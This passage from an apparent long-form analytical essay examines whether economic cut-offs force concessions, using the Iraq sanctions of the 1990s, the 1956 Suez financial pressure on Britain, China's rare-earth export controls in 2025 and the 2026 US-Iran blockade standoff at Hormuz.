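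Iraq did not give up any of Kuwait in response. Two leading sanctions scholars, Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, told the US Congress in December 1990 that sanctions would force Iraq out, although this might take more than a year. Their prediction was never fully tested, because the American-led coalition began its attack in January 1991 and expelled the Iraqi army in six weeks. But Iraq then endured another 12 years of sanctions while resisting demands that were easier to meet than giving up a conquest, so it is doubtful that a few more months would have been enough in 1991.

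In April 1991 the Security Council kept the sanctions in place but changed its demands, requiring Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, accept its border with Kuwait and pay reparations. Drezner finds that through the 1990s Iraq made concessions only when military threats accompanied the sanctions.

His explanation is that a government that expects more disputes with the holder will resist even a modest concession, because conceding would weaken it in the next one. A friendly government has less to fear from conceding. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building settlements in the occupied territories. The pressure was far milder than in Iraq's case and came with no threat of force. Israel's government refused and lost the election of June 1992, and its successor agreed to freeze new settlements. One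 pair of cases cannot prove the theory, but it fits the evidence on assurance from other disputes.

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had little reason to think that obeying would end the sanctions. Drezner notes that the states imposing them also had an unstated aim of removing him from power. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, publicly disagreed with governments that wanted to lift the sanctions once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons.

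### Selling oil for food

In 1991 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil and spend the money on food and medicine under UN supervision. Saddam's government rejected the offer as a violation of its sovereignty. The Council made a new offer in April 1995, which became the Oil-for-Food Programme, but the two sides took so long to agree on the details that the first food did not arrive until 1997.

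Buyers of Iraqi oil paid into an account that the UN controlled. The UN used part of the money for reparations and released the rest for goods it had approved. Supplies improved greatly from March 1998, according to an observer quoted in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017). But the Iraqi government still chose who bought the oil and who supplied the goods, and it took illegal payments from many of them, which a UN-appointed inquiry later put at about $1.8 billion. The government made several times as much by smuggling oil to its neighbours. The sanctions therefore let more through as the years passed, and much of it went to the people whom the countries enforcing them most wanted to put pressure on.

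### Whether the sanctions kept Iraq disarmed

The evidence that sanctions worked is stronger for Iraq's weapons than for Kuwait. When American-led forces invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove its supposed weapons of mass destruction, they found no stockpiles. The scholars George Lopez and David Cortright, among others, argued that sanctions and UN inspections had together kept Iraq disarmed. On their account, the loss of oil income stopped Saddam from rebuilding his army, and import controls denied him parts and materials for new weapons. They also said the sanctions helped push him to accept inspectors and long-term monitoring.

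Jentleson distinguishes sanctions that limit a target's military strength from those meant to change its conduct, and the argument about Iraq involves both. Keeping out money and machine parts limited Iraq's strength whether or not Saddam agreed, which in Schelling's terms is closer to brute force than to coercion. The inspections are better evidence of compliance, because the inspectors could do little unless Iraq let them in and showed them around.

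Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991, which was a substantial concession, but it kept no proper proof and denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. It stopped cooperating with the weapons inspectors in 1998, and they left. They returned in November 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade. This fits Drezner's view that Iraq gave way to military threats more than to sanctions alone. The American team that searched for weapons after the invasion concluded that Saddam had hoped to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. If so, the pressure contained him, as Lopez and Cortright argue, but did not change what he wanted. He had given up most of the weapons without convincing his enemies of it, and he got no relief from sanctions in return.

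### The dispute over child deaths

For many people the strongest objection to the sanctions was that they had killed hundreds of thousands of children. The claim came from a series of surveys, which Dyson and Cetorelli describe. They reported the following numbers of children who died before the age of five, per 1,000 births:

| Survey | Before sanctions | Under sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| International team, 1991 | 43 | 128 |
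| UN food agency, Baghdad, 1995 | 33 | 245 |
| Unicef, central and southern Iraq, 1999 | 56 | 131 |

The first survey's higher figure covered only January to August 1991, which included the war, the bombing and two uprisings. The second survey led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths due to sanctions. But when interviewers went back to the same Baghdad women in 1996 and 1997, they could not confirm many of the deaths, and some turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths.

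The 1999 survey, by Unicef, the UN children's agency, was much larger, covering 24,000 households in the centre and south, and seemed much better. A panel of experts found no problems with its methods. Unicef's director said that about 500,000 fewer children would have died from 1991 to 1998 if the progress of the 1980s had continued. Opponents of sanctions cited the survey for years. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, also cited it in 2010, when he told an official inquiry that the fall in child deaths since 2002 was the result of removing Saddam.

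But the Iraqi government had supplied the interviewers for the 1999 survey in the centre and south. Surveys in 2004, 2006 and 2011, after the government fell, also asked women about all the children they had borne, so they covered the same years. These surveys put the child death rate for 1995 to 2000 at around 40 per 1,000 and found only a slight rise between 1990 and 1991. Dyson had already noticed the conflict with the 1999 data in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009), when only two of the three later surveys were available. Once the third was available, Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the government had rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted. They do not know whether this happened during the interviews or when clerks entered the answers.

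*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the campaign group GICJ, rejects their conclusion and says that Iraqis held funerals for children almost every day. But funerals would have been that frequent at either rate. Blair's figures imply about 690,000 births a year, so even a rate of 40 per 1,000 would have meant some 28,000 deaths of young children annually, or more than 75 a day. A better objection is that the later surveys may have missed deaths. The organisers of the 2004 survey were worried enough about this to interview every household again. Still, it is hard to see how three surveys by different teams could all have missed a doubling of the death rate. The UN has since raised its estimate of life expectancy in Iraq for 2000 to 2005 from 57 to 70.

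The sanctions still did harm. In the 1970s, child mortality in Iraq was falling roughly in step with that of Syria and Jordan, but by 2010 to 2015 it was about twice theirs. Dyson and Cetorelli attribute most of this gap to Saddam's rule, including two wars and the persecution of the Kurds. Sanctions on other countries may also have killed many people, since *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* compares their effect on health to that of armed conflict. But the 1999 survey cannot show how many Iraqi children the sanctions killed. Drezner's 1999 statement that infant mortality rose sevenfold is also inconsistent with the later evidence.

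Saddam's government badly wanted the sanctions lifted. If Dyson and Cetorelli are right, the fraud also shows that it tried to end them by using the suffering of its own people to embarrass the countries imposing them.

### How rationing protected the rulers

Soon after the sanctions began, the Iraqi government started to ration food. Dyson and Cetorelli think that the rations, along with the government's growing skill at evading sanctions, probably helped to limit the harm to children. Rationing also made people more dependent on the state, because a family had to be on the government's register to receive flour, rice and other basics at a token price. Inflation at one stage exceeded 4,000 percent a year, according to Drezner, and wages bought so little that many families could not risk losing their place on the register, so the government could ask for loyalty in return for food.

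Saddam's government was willing to use food in this way. After it withdrew its army from the Kurdish north, it imposed its own embargo on the region, on top of the international one. The Oil-for-Food Programme later sent more supplies through the government's ration system in the rest of the country. These supplies fed people in need, but they also gave the state more to hand out.

The holders had hoped that hardship would turn Iraqis, or at least the army, against Saddam. Many Iraqis had already risen against him in March 1991, but his forces crushed the revolt in the south, and after that most of those who suffered under the sanctions had no means of changing the government's policy. The decision rule therefore has to count only the loss that the rulers feel. In the earlier example, a total cut-off put an expected loss of 60 on a target defending something worth 30, so the target yielded.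 If its rulers feel only a quarter of that loss, they weigh 15 against 30 and hold out. Tightening or prolonging the cut-off helps only if some of the extra loss reaches them. In Iraq the rulers could take the first share of whatever came in, and Drezner concludes that the sanctions, if anything, strengthened their hold on power.

Japan's leaders could not shift their loss onto civilians so easily. Even if civilians went without petrol, the navy still needed fuel for its ships, and Nagano and his colleagues could calculate when it would run out. The 1941 embargo directly affected the decision-makers, and they chose to attack.

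## Cut-offs that won concessions at Suez in 1956 and over rare earths in 2025

In 1941 Japan would have had to give up a decade of conquests in China to get American oil back. States that control a chokepoint have sometimes succeeded by asking for less. In 1956 the United States withheld dollars and oil from Britain, which abandoned an invasion of Egypt about a month later. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, and the United States suspended several measures against Chinese companies and ships. These are two of the strongest cases for the view that controlling a chokepoint can make even a powerful state give way.

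### How the invasion left Britain short of dollars

In July 1956 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, in which Britain and France had a controlling interest. Britain, France and Israel planned a joint attack to take the canal back. Israel invaded Sinai on 29 October, and British and French aircraft began bombing Egypt two days later. Egypt blocked the canal by sinking ships in it, and saboteurs in Syria destroyed three pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq.

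Robert Anderson, a former deputy defence secretary, described the resulting shortage to President Eisenhower and his advisers on 8 November, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council*. Tankers could bring Europe perhaps 800,000 barrels a day around southern Africa, and Venezuela and the American Gulf coast could supply another 450,000, but Europe would still be 10 to 15 percent short. It had enough crude oil in stock for about two weeks and enough refined products for a month to six weeks.

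Britain could probably have coped with a shortage of that size, but it had to pay for the replacement oil in dollars. EPRINC (1956), an oil industry report from that December, notes that Britain would also take in less gold and fewer dollars, because it would have less Middle Eastern oil to sell to other European countries, which settled three-quarters of their trade balances in gold or dollars.

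Britain also needed dollars to hold the pound at its fixed rate of $2.80. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that the Bank of England defended the rate by buying pounds with its dollar reserves, which it tried to keep above $2 billion. It assumed that the markets would expect a devaluation if reserves fell below that level. Speculators risked almost nothing by betting on a devaluation. Someone who changed £1,000 into $2,800 could buy back £1,167 if the pound fell to $2.40, and would recover the £1,000 if it didn't fall. Each sale of pounds cost the Bank more dollars and made a devaluation look more likely. Britain was earning more abroad than it spent, so the danger came almost entirely from lost confidence.

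### What the United States withheld

The United States refused Britain help it had expected, rather than withdrawing help it was already getting. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, had sounded out the American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, in September and got no promises, but came home confident of support. France was more careful and in October arranged to draw all it could from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency. Britain could have drawn $561 million under the IMF's ordinary rules, but by November it needed American backing to do so. Humphrey said that backing would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

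American oil companies had also prepared a plan months earlier to pool their tankers and supply Europe in an emergency, but officials decided on 4 November not to start it. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956* calls oil a "vital card" for persuading Britain and France, and records the chairman's conclusion that the United States should "play hard-to-get". Four days later, Humphrey wanted the plan ready to start once the two countries complied, "just as soon as the gong sounded". Eisenhower agreed to consider starting it once there was a ceasefire and a UN force was working in Egypt.

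The Americans also waited because Saudi Arabia had banned oil shipments to Britain and France, and Eisenhower feared that angry Arab governments would cut off everyone's oil if he seemed to be rescuing the invaders. On 15 November the acting secretary of state, Herbert Hoover Jr., complained about a newspaper story that Washington was withholding oil to force compliance. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 304th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that he called the story erroneous. But Hoover had attended the meeting on 4 November, so his denial is hard to accept in full.

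### The ceasefire and Macmillan's figure

The British Cabinet agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, the day after the first British and French troops landed. Kunz (1990) notes that several ministers' memoirs and biographies say that Macmillan decided the matter. By these accounts, he told his colleagues that Britain had lost £100 million ($280 million) of its reserves in a week. The true figure, which he received the next day, was $85 million. He also reportedly said that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was helping to dump pounds on the market, but Kunz finds that American official holdings of sterling fell by only £4 million between the end of September and the end of December. Macmillan was right, however, that Washington would block an IMF loan.

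Kunz believes that Macmillan misled the Cabinet on purpose, though other historians deny that he lied about the reserves. The evidence for what he said comes mostly from books published long afterwards. Britain lost $279 million in November, which at $2.80 to the pound is almost exactly £100 million, so someone looking back could have attributed the month's total to its first week. Macmillan's biographer, Alistair Horne, had repeated the larger figure but used $85 million in The Spectator in 1996. If Kunz is right, ministers gave way because of a loss that Britain would not reach for another three weeks.

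### From ceasefire to withdrawal

Macmillan assumed that a ceasefire alone would restore American support and that British troops could stay in Egypt. But the UN resolution of 2 November had also called for withdrawal, and the Americans insisted on it. The serious run on the pound then began. November's losses reached $200 million by the 16th, and heavy selling in New York followed on the 20th and 21st. On 22 November Macmillan sent Humphrey a telegram, reproduced in The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*, appealing for help to prevent "an economic disaster for the free world", but Humphrey did not relent.

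By then the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, was preparing to give way. A note by Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, in the National Library of Sweden's *Aide Memoire*, records that Lloyd brought him definite proposals for withdrawal before leaving New York on 27 November. Washington started the oil plan on 30 November. A State Department telegram shows that officials gave Lloyd advance notice because they believed it might help him in talks with the French that day.

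The minutes of the 1 December Cabinet meeting, in CVCE's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet at 10 Downing Street* (2014), closely link Britain's finances to its withdrawal. Macmillan reported that the reserves had fallen just below $2 billion, and that loan repayments and other debts would take at least another $300 million in December. He saw no prospect of a fundamental improvement without normal relations with the United States, IMF credit and a waiver of payments on an American loan. Ministers then worked on the statement announcing withdrawal, and wanted it to end with the claim that Britain had achieved its original objectives.

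Lloyd announced the withdrawal on 3 December, and the government set a deadline of 22 December. Also on 3 December, Humphrey, who had been resisting a large IMF loan, abruptly proposed one of $1.3 billion, with $561 million available at once and the rest in reserve. Macmillan could therefore tell Parliament about the November losses and the coming support in one speech, and the run on the pound ended.

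Soviet threats may have contributed to the ceasefire. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France. Anthony Eden, the prime minister, later wrote that the run on the pound was the worse danger, though he would probably not have wanted to admit giving in to Moscow. But the threats do not explain the withdrawal four weeks later. By mid-November, Hoover considered Soviet talk of sending volunteers to Egypt mainly a show. The British and French were still sending Eisenhower alarmed messages about Russia, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation*, but they used the danger to argue for a meeting with him.

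The UN General Assembly could not enforce its votes, but it told Britain exactly what would end the pressure. Acting on a Canadian proposal reported to the Commons (Hansard, 1956), it also began to set up an emergency force that could replace the British troops. This made it easier for Britain to leave without seeming simply to surrender.

Bogdanor (2015), in *The Suez Crisis, 1956*, calls Suez the most divisive foreign policy issue in British politics since the Second World War, except perhaps for Iraq, but attributes the failure largely to American opposition. The government sent in troops despite protests at home and withdrew them when it ran short of dollars. Financial pressure is therefore the best explanation for the withdrawal, although the ceasefire probably had several causes.

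By December, British and French forces held the canal only from Port Said to Qantara, about a quarter of its length, and no ship could use it. They had not removed Nasser either, so Britain had less to give up than it had hoped to win in October. The Americans made it abandon a foothold, which was much easier than making it hand over a working canal.

### China's control of magnets

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly plentiful but hard to separate from each other. Their most valuable use is in permanent magnets, which go into electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors and weapons. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 percent. China made 94 percent of sintered permanent magnets, the kind most widely used in cars and industry, up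 from about half in 2005.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world's exports to the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The seven included dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep working at high temperatures. Free Malaysia Today's *Auto sector reels from China's rare earth restrictions* (2025) reported that exporters needed a licence whatever the destination. If China had restricted sales only to the United States, buyers elsewhere could have resold the magnets to Americans, much as oil companies redirected cargoes in 1973. Licensing all exports made this harder, but it also hurt countries that had no part in the dispute.

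Exports fell sharply in April and May. According to the Deccan Herald, a petrol car contains only about a quarter of a kilogram of rare earths, but it has magnets in dozens of small parts, including side mirrors, oil pumps and windscreen wipers. A factory missing one of those parts may be unable to finish the car. Several European parts plants closed temporarily. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, listed BMW, Suzuki and Ford among the affected companies, with problems ranging from minor delays at suppliers to month-long halts for some models.

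Manufacturers hoped a tariff deal between the two governments in Geneva in May would bring quick relief, but in June they were still waiting for licences. Shipments recovered over the following months, but prices outside China stayed high. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) found that some prices were six times higher in Europe than in China.

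### The October rules and the truce

In late September 2025 the United States tightened its own export controls. It already restricted sales to a list of foreign companies, and it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by those on the list. This covered many Chinese subsidiaries.

On 9 October China announced much wider controls. It added five more rare earths to the list, including holmium, which magnet makers had been adopting since April to replace the metals already under control. It also restricted some battery materials, as well as the refining and magnet-making equipment that other countries would need to build their own rare-earth industry. From 1 December, companies would need a Chinese licence even for goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for more than 0.1 percent of the goods' value, or if the makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology.

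The IEA estimated that full enforcement of the controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is the value of output that depends on the metals, so actual losses would probably be much smaller. Trump responded to the controls by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The main terms on trade controls, from the White House summary that Fortune (2025), EY (2025) and TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reported, were as follows:

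| Side | Measure | Effect of the truce |
|---|---|---|
| China | Export controls announced on 9 October | Suspended worldwide for one year |
| China | Licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | General licences for American users and their suppliers |
| China | Investigations of American chip companies | Ended |
| United States | Extension of export controls to subsidiaries | Suspended for one year from 10 November |
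| United States | Measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries | Suspended for one year from 10 November |
| United States | Additional 100 percent tariff | Not imposed |

China's April licensing rules remained in force. Most of the October rules had not yet taken effect, so the United States conceded largely at the threat stage, after the spring shortages had shown that the threat was serious. The strongest evidence of coercion is that Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries, a security measure it had adopted only a month earlier.

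The case is still weaker than Suez, because both sides made threats and backed down. China suspended its newest controls while facing a large tariff, and much of what the United States gave up was also new. The truce mostly returned the two countries to where they had been in September and left the long-standing American controls on advanced chips in place.

The two governments briefly renewed the truce in November 2026. The day before the suspension of the October rules was due to end, China extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Washington also formalised the extension (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). After another meeting between Trump and Xi, China extended a separate suspension of mineral controls aimed at the United States, to 27 January according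 to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). The April licensing rules still applied at the start of December, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

### How long other sources would take

Other countries have started to build their own supply. Magnet plants opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025, and new American refineries and higher output in Malaysia slightly reduced China's share of refining. Capacity outside China is still relatively small, according to BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026).

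The IEA puts the cost of meeting the rest of the world's needs at about $60 billion over ten years. That is little compared with the production at risk, but money can't quickly solve the other problems. New mines take about eight years on average. Refiners have to handle ores that often contain uranium and thorium, and magnet makers need specialised machines that few companies outside China sell. One important process has only one equipment supplier outside China, and its equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as Chinese equipment. In its July 2026 outlook, the IEA expects that planned magnet plants outside China will be able to use only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside China could produce by 2035.

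Buyers can protect themselves sooner by using less or keeping stocks. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers together cut the country's rare-earth demand by 30 percent. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports for every country outside China would cost about $200 million a year to run. A large enough reserve would give factories time to adapt to a new cut-off instead of stopping within weeks.

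### Why Britain and the United States could yield

Both targets faced heavy losses within weeks and had no quick substitute. Britain could not raise enough dollars without American help, and carmakers could not build a magnet industry before their parts ran out. But fast, severe damage had not been enough to make Japan comply in 1941. Britain and the United States also had much less to lose by complying than Japan had.

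Britain had to leave Egypt, but its own territory and system of government were safe, and the demand came from its most important ally. The United States had to suspend rules that it could bring back later. Neither concession left the target much less able to defend itself against the next demand. In the decision rule, the stake, V, was therefore small, while the loss was large and had little to offset it.

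The harm to a country can differ from the harm to its leader. Eden resigned in January 1957, officially because of ill health, after Suez had ruined his reputation. Macmillan, who had pressed for the ceasefire, succeeded him. A prime minister with firmer control of the Cabinet might have held out longer, even though the country had good reason to yield.

The United States and China also offered different kinds of relief. On the day Britain announced its withdrawal, Humphrey agreed to a loan large enough to end the run on the pound, and the United States had no further demand that depended on sterling. China has suspended its widest controls for a year and then for two months, so it can threaten to restore them whenever it negotiates with the United States. That threat preserves China's influence for now, but it gives American companies and their government a strong reason to pay for supplies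 from elsewhere.

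## The double blockade at the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Iran have held out against each other for most of 2026, whereas Britain in 1956 and the United States in 2025 each gave way within weeks. Iran restricts shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, while the US Navy stops ships from using Iranian ports. By early December neither had got what it wanted, and the outcome is still open. Many of the claims about the standoff come from the two governments, each of which has a reason to appear able to outlast the other.

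### From the attack to the failed truce

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. Iran's armed forces then restricted traffic through the strait, which runs between Iran and Oman. Before the war, the strait carried one-fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas shipments, according to *Iran and Oman plan for temporary Hormuz corridor as impasse with US persists* (Ehab and Choukeir, 2026).

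By March the flow of oil through the strait had dropped from around 20 million barrels a day to "a trickle", according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026), which called it the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Gulf producers could not ship or store much of their oil, so they stopped pumping it. In May Zawya (2026) reported the IEA's estimate that they had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day and had already lost over a billion barrels. The daily loss was more than 13 percent of world consumption in 2025. The Arab cut-off of 1973 removed about 8 percent at its worst, by Brookings' estimate.

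The American blockade began on 13 April and covered all vessels entering or leaving Iranian ports and coastal areas, according to a Euronews report quoted in NEXTA's *IEA sees gradual Hormuz recovery tipping into significant 2027 surplus*. Two days earlier, an American destroyer had started clearing mines from the strait.

In mid-June Iran and the United States signed the Islamabad Memorandum. OEDigital reported that, as the central exchange, Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade. The memorandum also renewed an earlier ceasefire and left a final settlement to later talks. Oil began to move almost at once, and by the start of July the region was loading 20 million barrels a day. The IEA's figures imply that North Sea crude then cost about $71 a barrel, close to the 2025 average.

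Fighting resumed in early July and the strait effectively closed again. Loadings fell to around 12 million barrels a day later that month, and the oil price reached $105 on 23 July. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* for September 2026, the United States renewed its blockade after Iran attacked tankers in the strait. The Treasury also announced new sanctions on Iranian oil.

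The two sides have not returned to the intense fighting of the spring, though they still exchange strikes. Oman's foreign minister hoped in late August to announce a temporary shipping corridor, but in October Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait. On 24 November Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026) reported that Iran had ordered the closure to be tightened day by day. A week later Mohsen Rezaei, who runs Iran's top security council, told an American television audience that the blockade was an act of war and that Iran had prepared to break it, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026). He also threatened American-owned data centres in the Gulf.

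### How each side enforces its closure

Iran can deter many ships from crossing the strait by attacking a few. It has used drones and mines, and shipowners then decide for themselves whether to risk the crossing. They need insurance against acts of war, which insurers can make more expensive or withdraw at short notice after an attack. Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* that traffic came close to a standstill on 14 August after attacks on two more vessels. Iran says it is acting against ships that try to pass without its permission.

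Iran also makes claims that outsiders cannot confirm. In November the Revolutionary Guards, the force behind much of the campaign, said that three tankers had struck mines while under American escort. The Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises merchant ships, called the report unconfirmed. Even a false claim can serve Iran's purpose if it frightens shipowners or insurers.

The American blockade relies on warships intercepting individual vessels. A US Navy photograph released on 8 May, for example, shows the destroyer *Rafael Peralta* enforcing it against an Iranian crude tanker, the *Herby*. Interception can be lethal. NEXTA's digest cites a CBS report that an American strike on an Iranian tanker in June killed three Indian sailors, who were among at least 14 merchant seafarers who had died in the war by then. The navy can watch Iran's southern ports closely, but it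 cannot stop trade across Iran's land borders or the Caspian Sea.

American forces also help other countries' oil get past Iran. In June the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said they were sometimes escorting more than 20 ships a night, according to gCaptain's *US Ships Escort Oil Tankers Through Hormuz at Night, Burgum Says* (2026). The tankers cross in darkness, close to Oman, with the transponders that broadcast their position switched off. Many of them only shuttle oil to the Gulf of Oman, where they pump it into other tankers for the longer voyage. FleetLeaks' *Hormuz Oil Traffic Goes 'Dark' as US Flips Iran's Playbook* (2026) cites an estimate by Kpler, a shipping analytics firm, that about 80 percent of August's traffic was crossing this way.

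One of these ships was the *Kiku*, a Greek-owned supertanker. An Iranian drone hit it in the early summer but failed to explode. In late July it loaded crude in Qatar. FleetLeaks reports that it vanished from tracking services off Dubai on July 31 to make another escorted crossing.

Iran responded by attacking ships outside the strait as well. Oil transfers between tankers in the Gulf of Oman had slowed by 20 July, according to satellite images and shipping sources cited in *Oil transfer activity in Gulf of Oman slows following ship attacks* (Saul, 2026).

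Counts of visible ships understate traffic through the strait because some ships cross secretly. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) gives a pre-war average of about 138 ships a day, which means about eight a day were crossing visibly in early December. In mid-August, when visible traffic had also nearly stopped, the US Department of Energy estimated that at least 8 million barrels a day were still getting through. The US government wants the escorts to look successful, but export data from the autumn also show a large recovery. Iran's order of late November may have reduced the real traffic since then, but a count of visible ships would be a poor guide to how much.

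### How the world replaced the oil

Some oil can avoid the strait by pipeline. Saudi Arabia's East-West Pipeline runs to Yanbu, on the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates has a pipeline to its coast on the Gulf of Oman. These routes are also vulnerable. Tankers sailing from Yanbu to Asia normally leave the Red Sea through the Bab el-Mandeb strait, beside Yemen. After attacks there, Yanbu's exports fell by about half from July to August. Saudi Arabia sent more oil north through the Suez Canal, a longer and more expensive route to Asia. The Houthis, Iran-backed rebels in Yemen, then attacked the pipeline itself, which stopped shipments for a time.

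Despite these setbacks, September was the best month for Gulf producers since the war began. MarineLink's *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast* (2026) reports that oil flows from the Gulf, excluding Iran's, recovered to more than 81 percent of their pre-war level. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Crude Rises in Later Snapshot as IEA Sees Fourth-Quarter Surplus* (2026), the region's exports in October were 26 percent below the pre-war level.

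Lower demand offset more of the lost supply than anything else did. From March to September, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, while demand was down by 5 million in the second quarter and 3.8 million in the third, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Some of the drop in demand came from switching to electric or more efficient vehicles, but much of it came from people and firms going without fuel because it was expensive or unavailable.

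Countries also drew down their stocks by 410 million barrels between the end of February and the end of July, or about 2.7 million a day. In March the IEA's members, whose shared reserves date from the aftermath of the 1973 embargo, pledged a record emergency release. The last 71 million barrels of it are due by the end of February 2027. Producers in the Americas are adding about 1.6 million barrels a day this year. The world also started with a surplus, having produced 1.9 million barrels a day more than it used in 2025, according to the EIA.

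The price took longer to improve than the volume. The EIA's average spot prices for Brent, the international benchmark, continued to rise even as Gulf exports recovered:

| Period | Brent, dollars a barrel |
|---|---|
| 2025 average | 69 |
| July 2026 | 84 |
| August 2026 | 91 |
| September 2026 | 114 |
| October 2026 | 124 |

Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*, a Turkish report on the US Energy Information Administration's November outlook, attributes higher oil prices to shrinking stocks, attacks on tankers, a shortage of ships and higher freight costs. Adjusted for inflation, October's oil price was the highest since July 2022.

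The pressure had eased by November, when the IEA found that supply was exceeding demand for the first time since the war began and expected a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day for the fourth quarter, according to gCaptain's *World Oil Market is Returning to Surplus as Gulf Exports Recover* (2026). Brent futures, which are contracts for later delivery, stood at $95.71 on 13 November.

### Who has paid

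The United States produces most of the oil it uses, but its drivers still pay the world price. The EIA expected petrol to average $3.91 a gallon in 2026, up from $3.10 in 2025. Diesel prices reached a record in September and were forecast to stay above $6 a gallon in October. Yet the EIA still expected the American economy to grow 2.1 percent in 2026, the same as in 2025. Households that heat with oil face sharply higher bills this winter, but they make up only about 3 percent of American households.

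Iran's neighbours have suffered far more. The IEA's August report gives their output, and Iran's, in millions of barrels a day:

| Producer | June | July | Capacity | Share of capacity in use, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 2.41 | 2.88 | 4.87 | 59% |
| Kuwait | 1.46 | 1.74 | 2.88 | 60% |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.34 | 8.24 | 12.11 | 68% |
| Iran | 2.30 | 2.63 | 3.80 | 69% |

By this measure Iraq and Kuwait were worse off than Iran, the country under blockade. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia leaves much of its capacity idle even in peacetime, and Iran refines much of its crude for its own use, so its wells can keep running when its exports stop. The June truce also eased both closures for part of the period. But the table shows how much of the harm from Iran's closure fell on countries that could not lift the American blockade.

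Asian importers bought most of the oil that passed through the strait before the war, and they now pay more for oil and wait longer for it. China was still drawing down its crude stocks in July. Shortages of refined fuels and of liquefied petroleum gas, a common cooking fuel in Asia, have lasted longer than the worst of the crude shortage. Their governments can urge Washington to settle, but they have no more power to meet Iran's demands than the Dutch had to make Israel withdraw in 1973.

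Evidence about hardship inside Iran is thinner. In August, Al-Monitor's *Iran, Qatar hold Hormuz talks as US blockade chokes Iran oil imports* (2026) reported that the blockade was restricting oil supplies to Iran during a domestic shortage. An oil exporter can run short if its refineries cannot make enough fuel. Global Rift reports that the government was rationing bread by the start of December. This may indicate serious scarcity, though in Iraq rationing also strengthened the government's control over the population.

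### What each side has demanded and conceded

On 4 October, The National's *Iran says Strait of Hormuz will not reopen until seven conditions are met* (2026) reported Iran's terms for lifting its closure of the strait. Iranian state television presents the conditions as a basis for ending the whole war, so they cover much more than the American blockade. Iran also claims the right to decide who may use the strait and has discussed managing traffic with Oman.

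The American demand most directly connected to the blockade is that Iran stop attacking ships and let them pass freely. A much larger dispute lies behind it. In 2025 the Trump administration demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and Iran refused. The more of that dispute Washington tries to settle with the blockade, the more Iran has at stake.

The only substantial concessions so far came in June, when Iran let shipping resume and the United States let Iranian ports reopen. Each side lifted its blockade in exchange for the other doing the same, much as the Soviet Union and the Western powers did over Berlin in 1949. This is some evidence that both felt the pressure, but weak evidence that either submitted, because both concessions were reversible and both sides reversed them within weeks. In August a senior Iranian source said that talks on building on the June agreement had made no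 progress.

### Whether either side is winning

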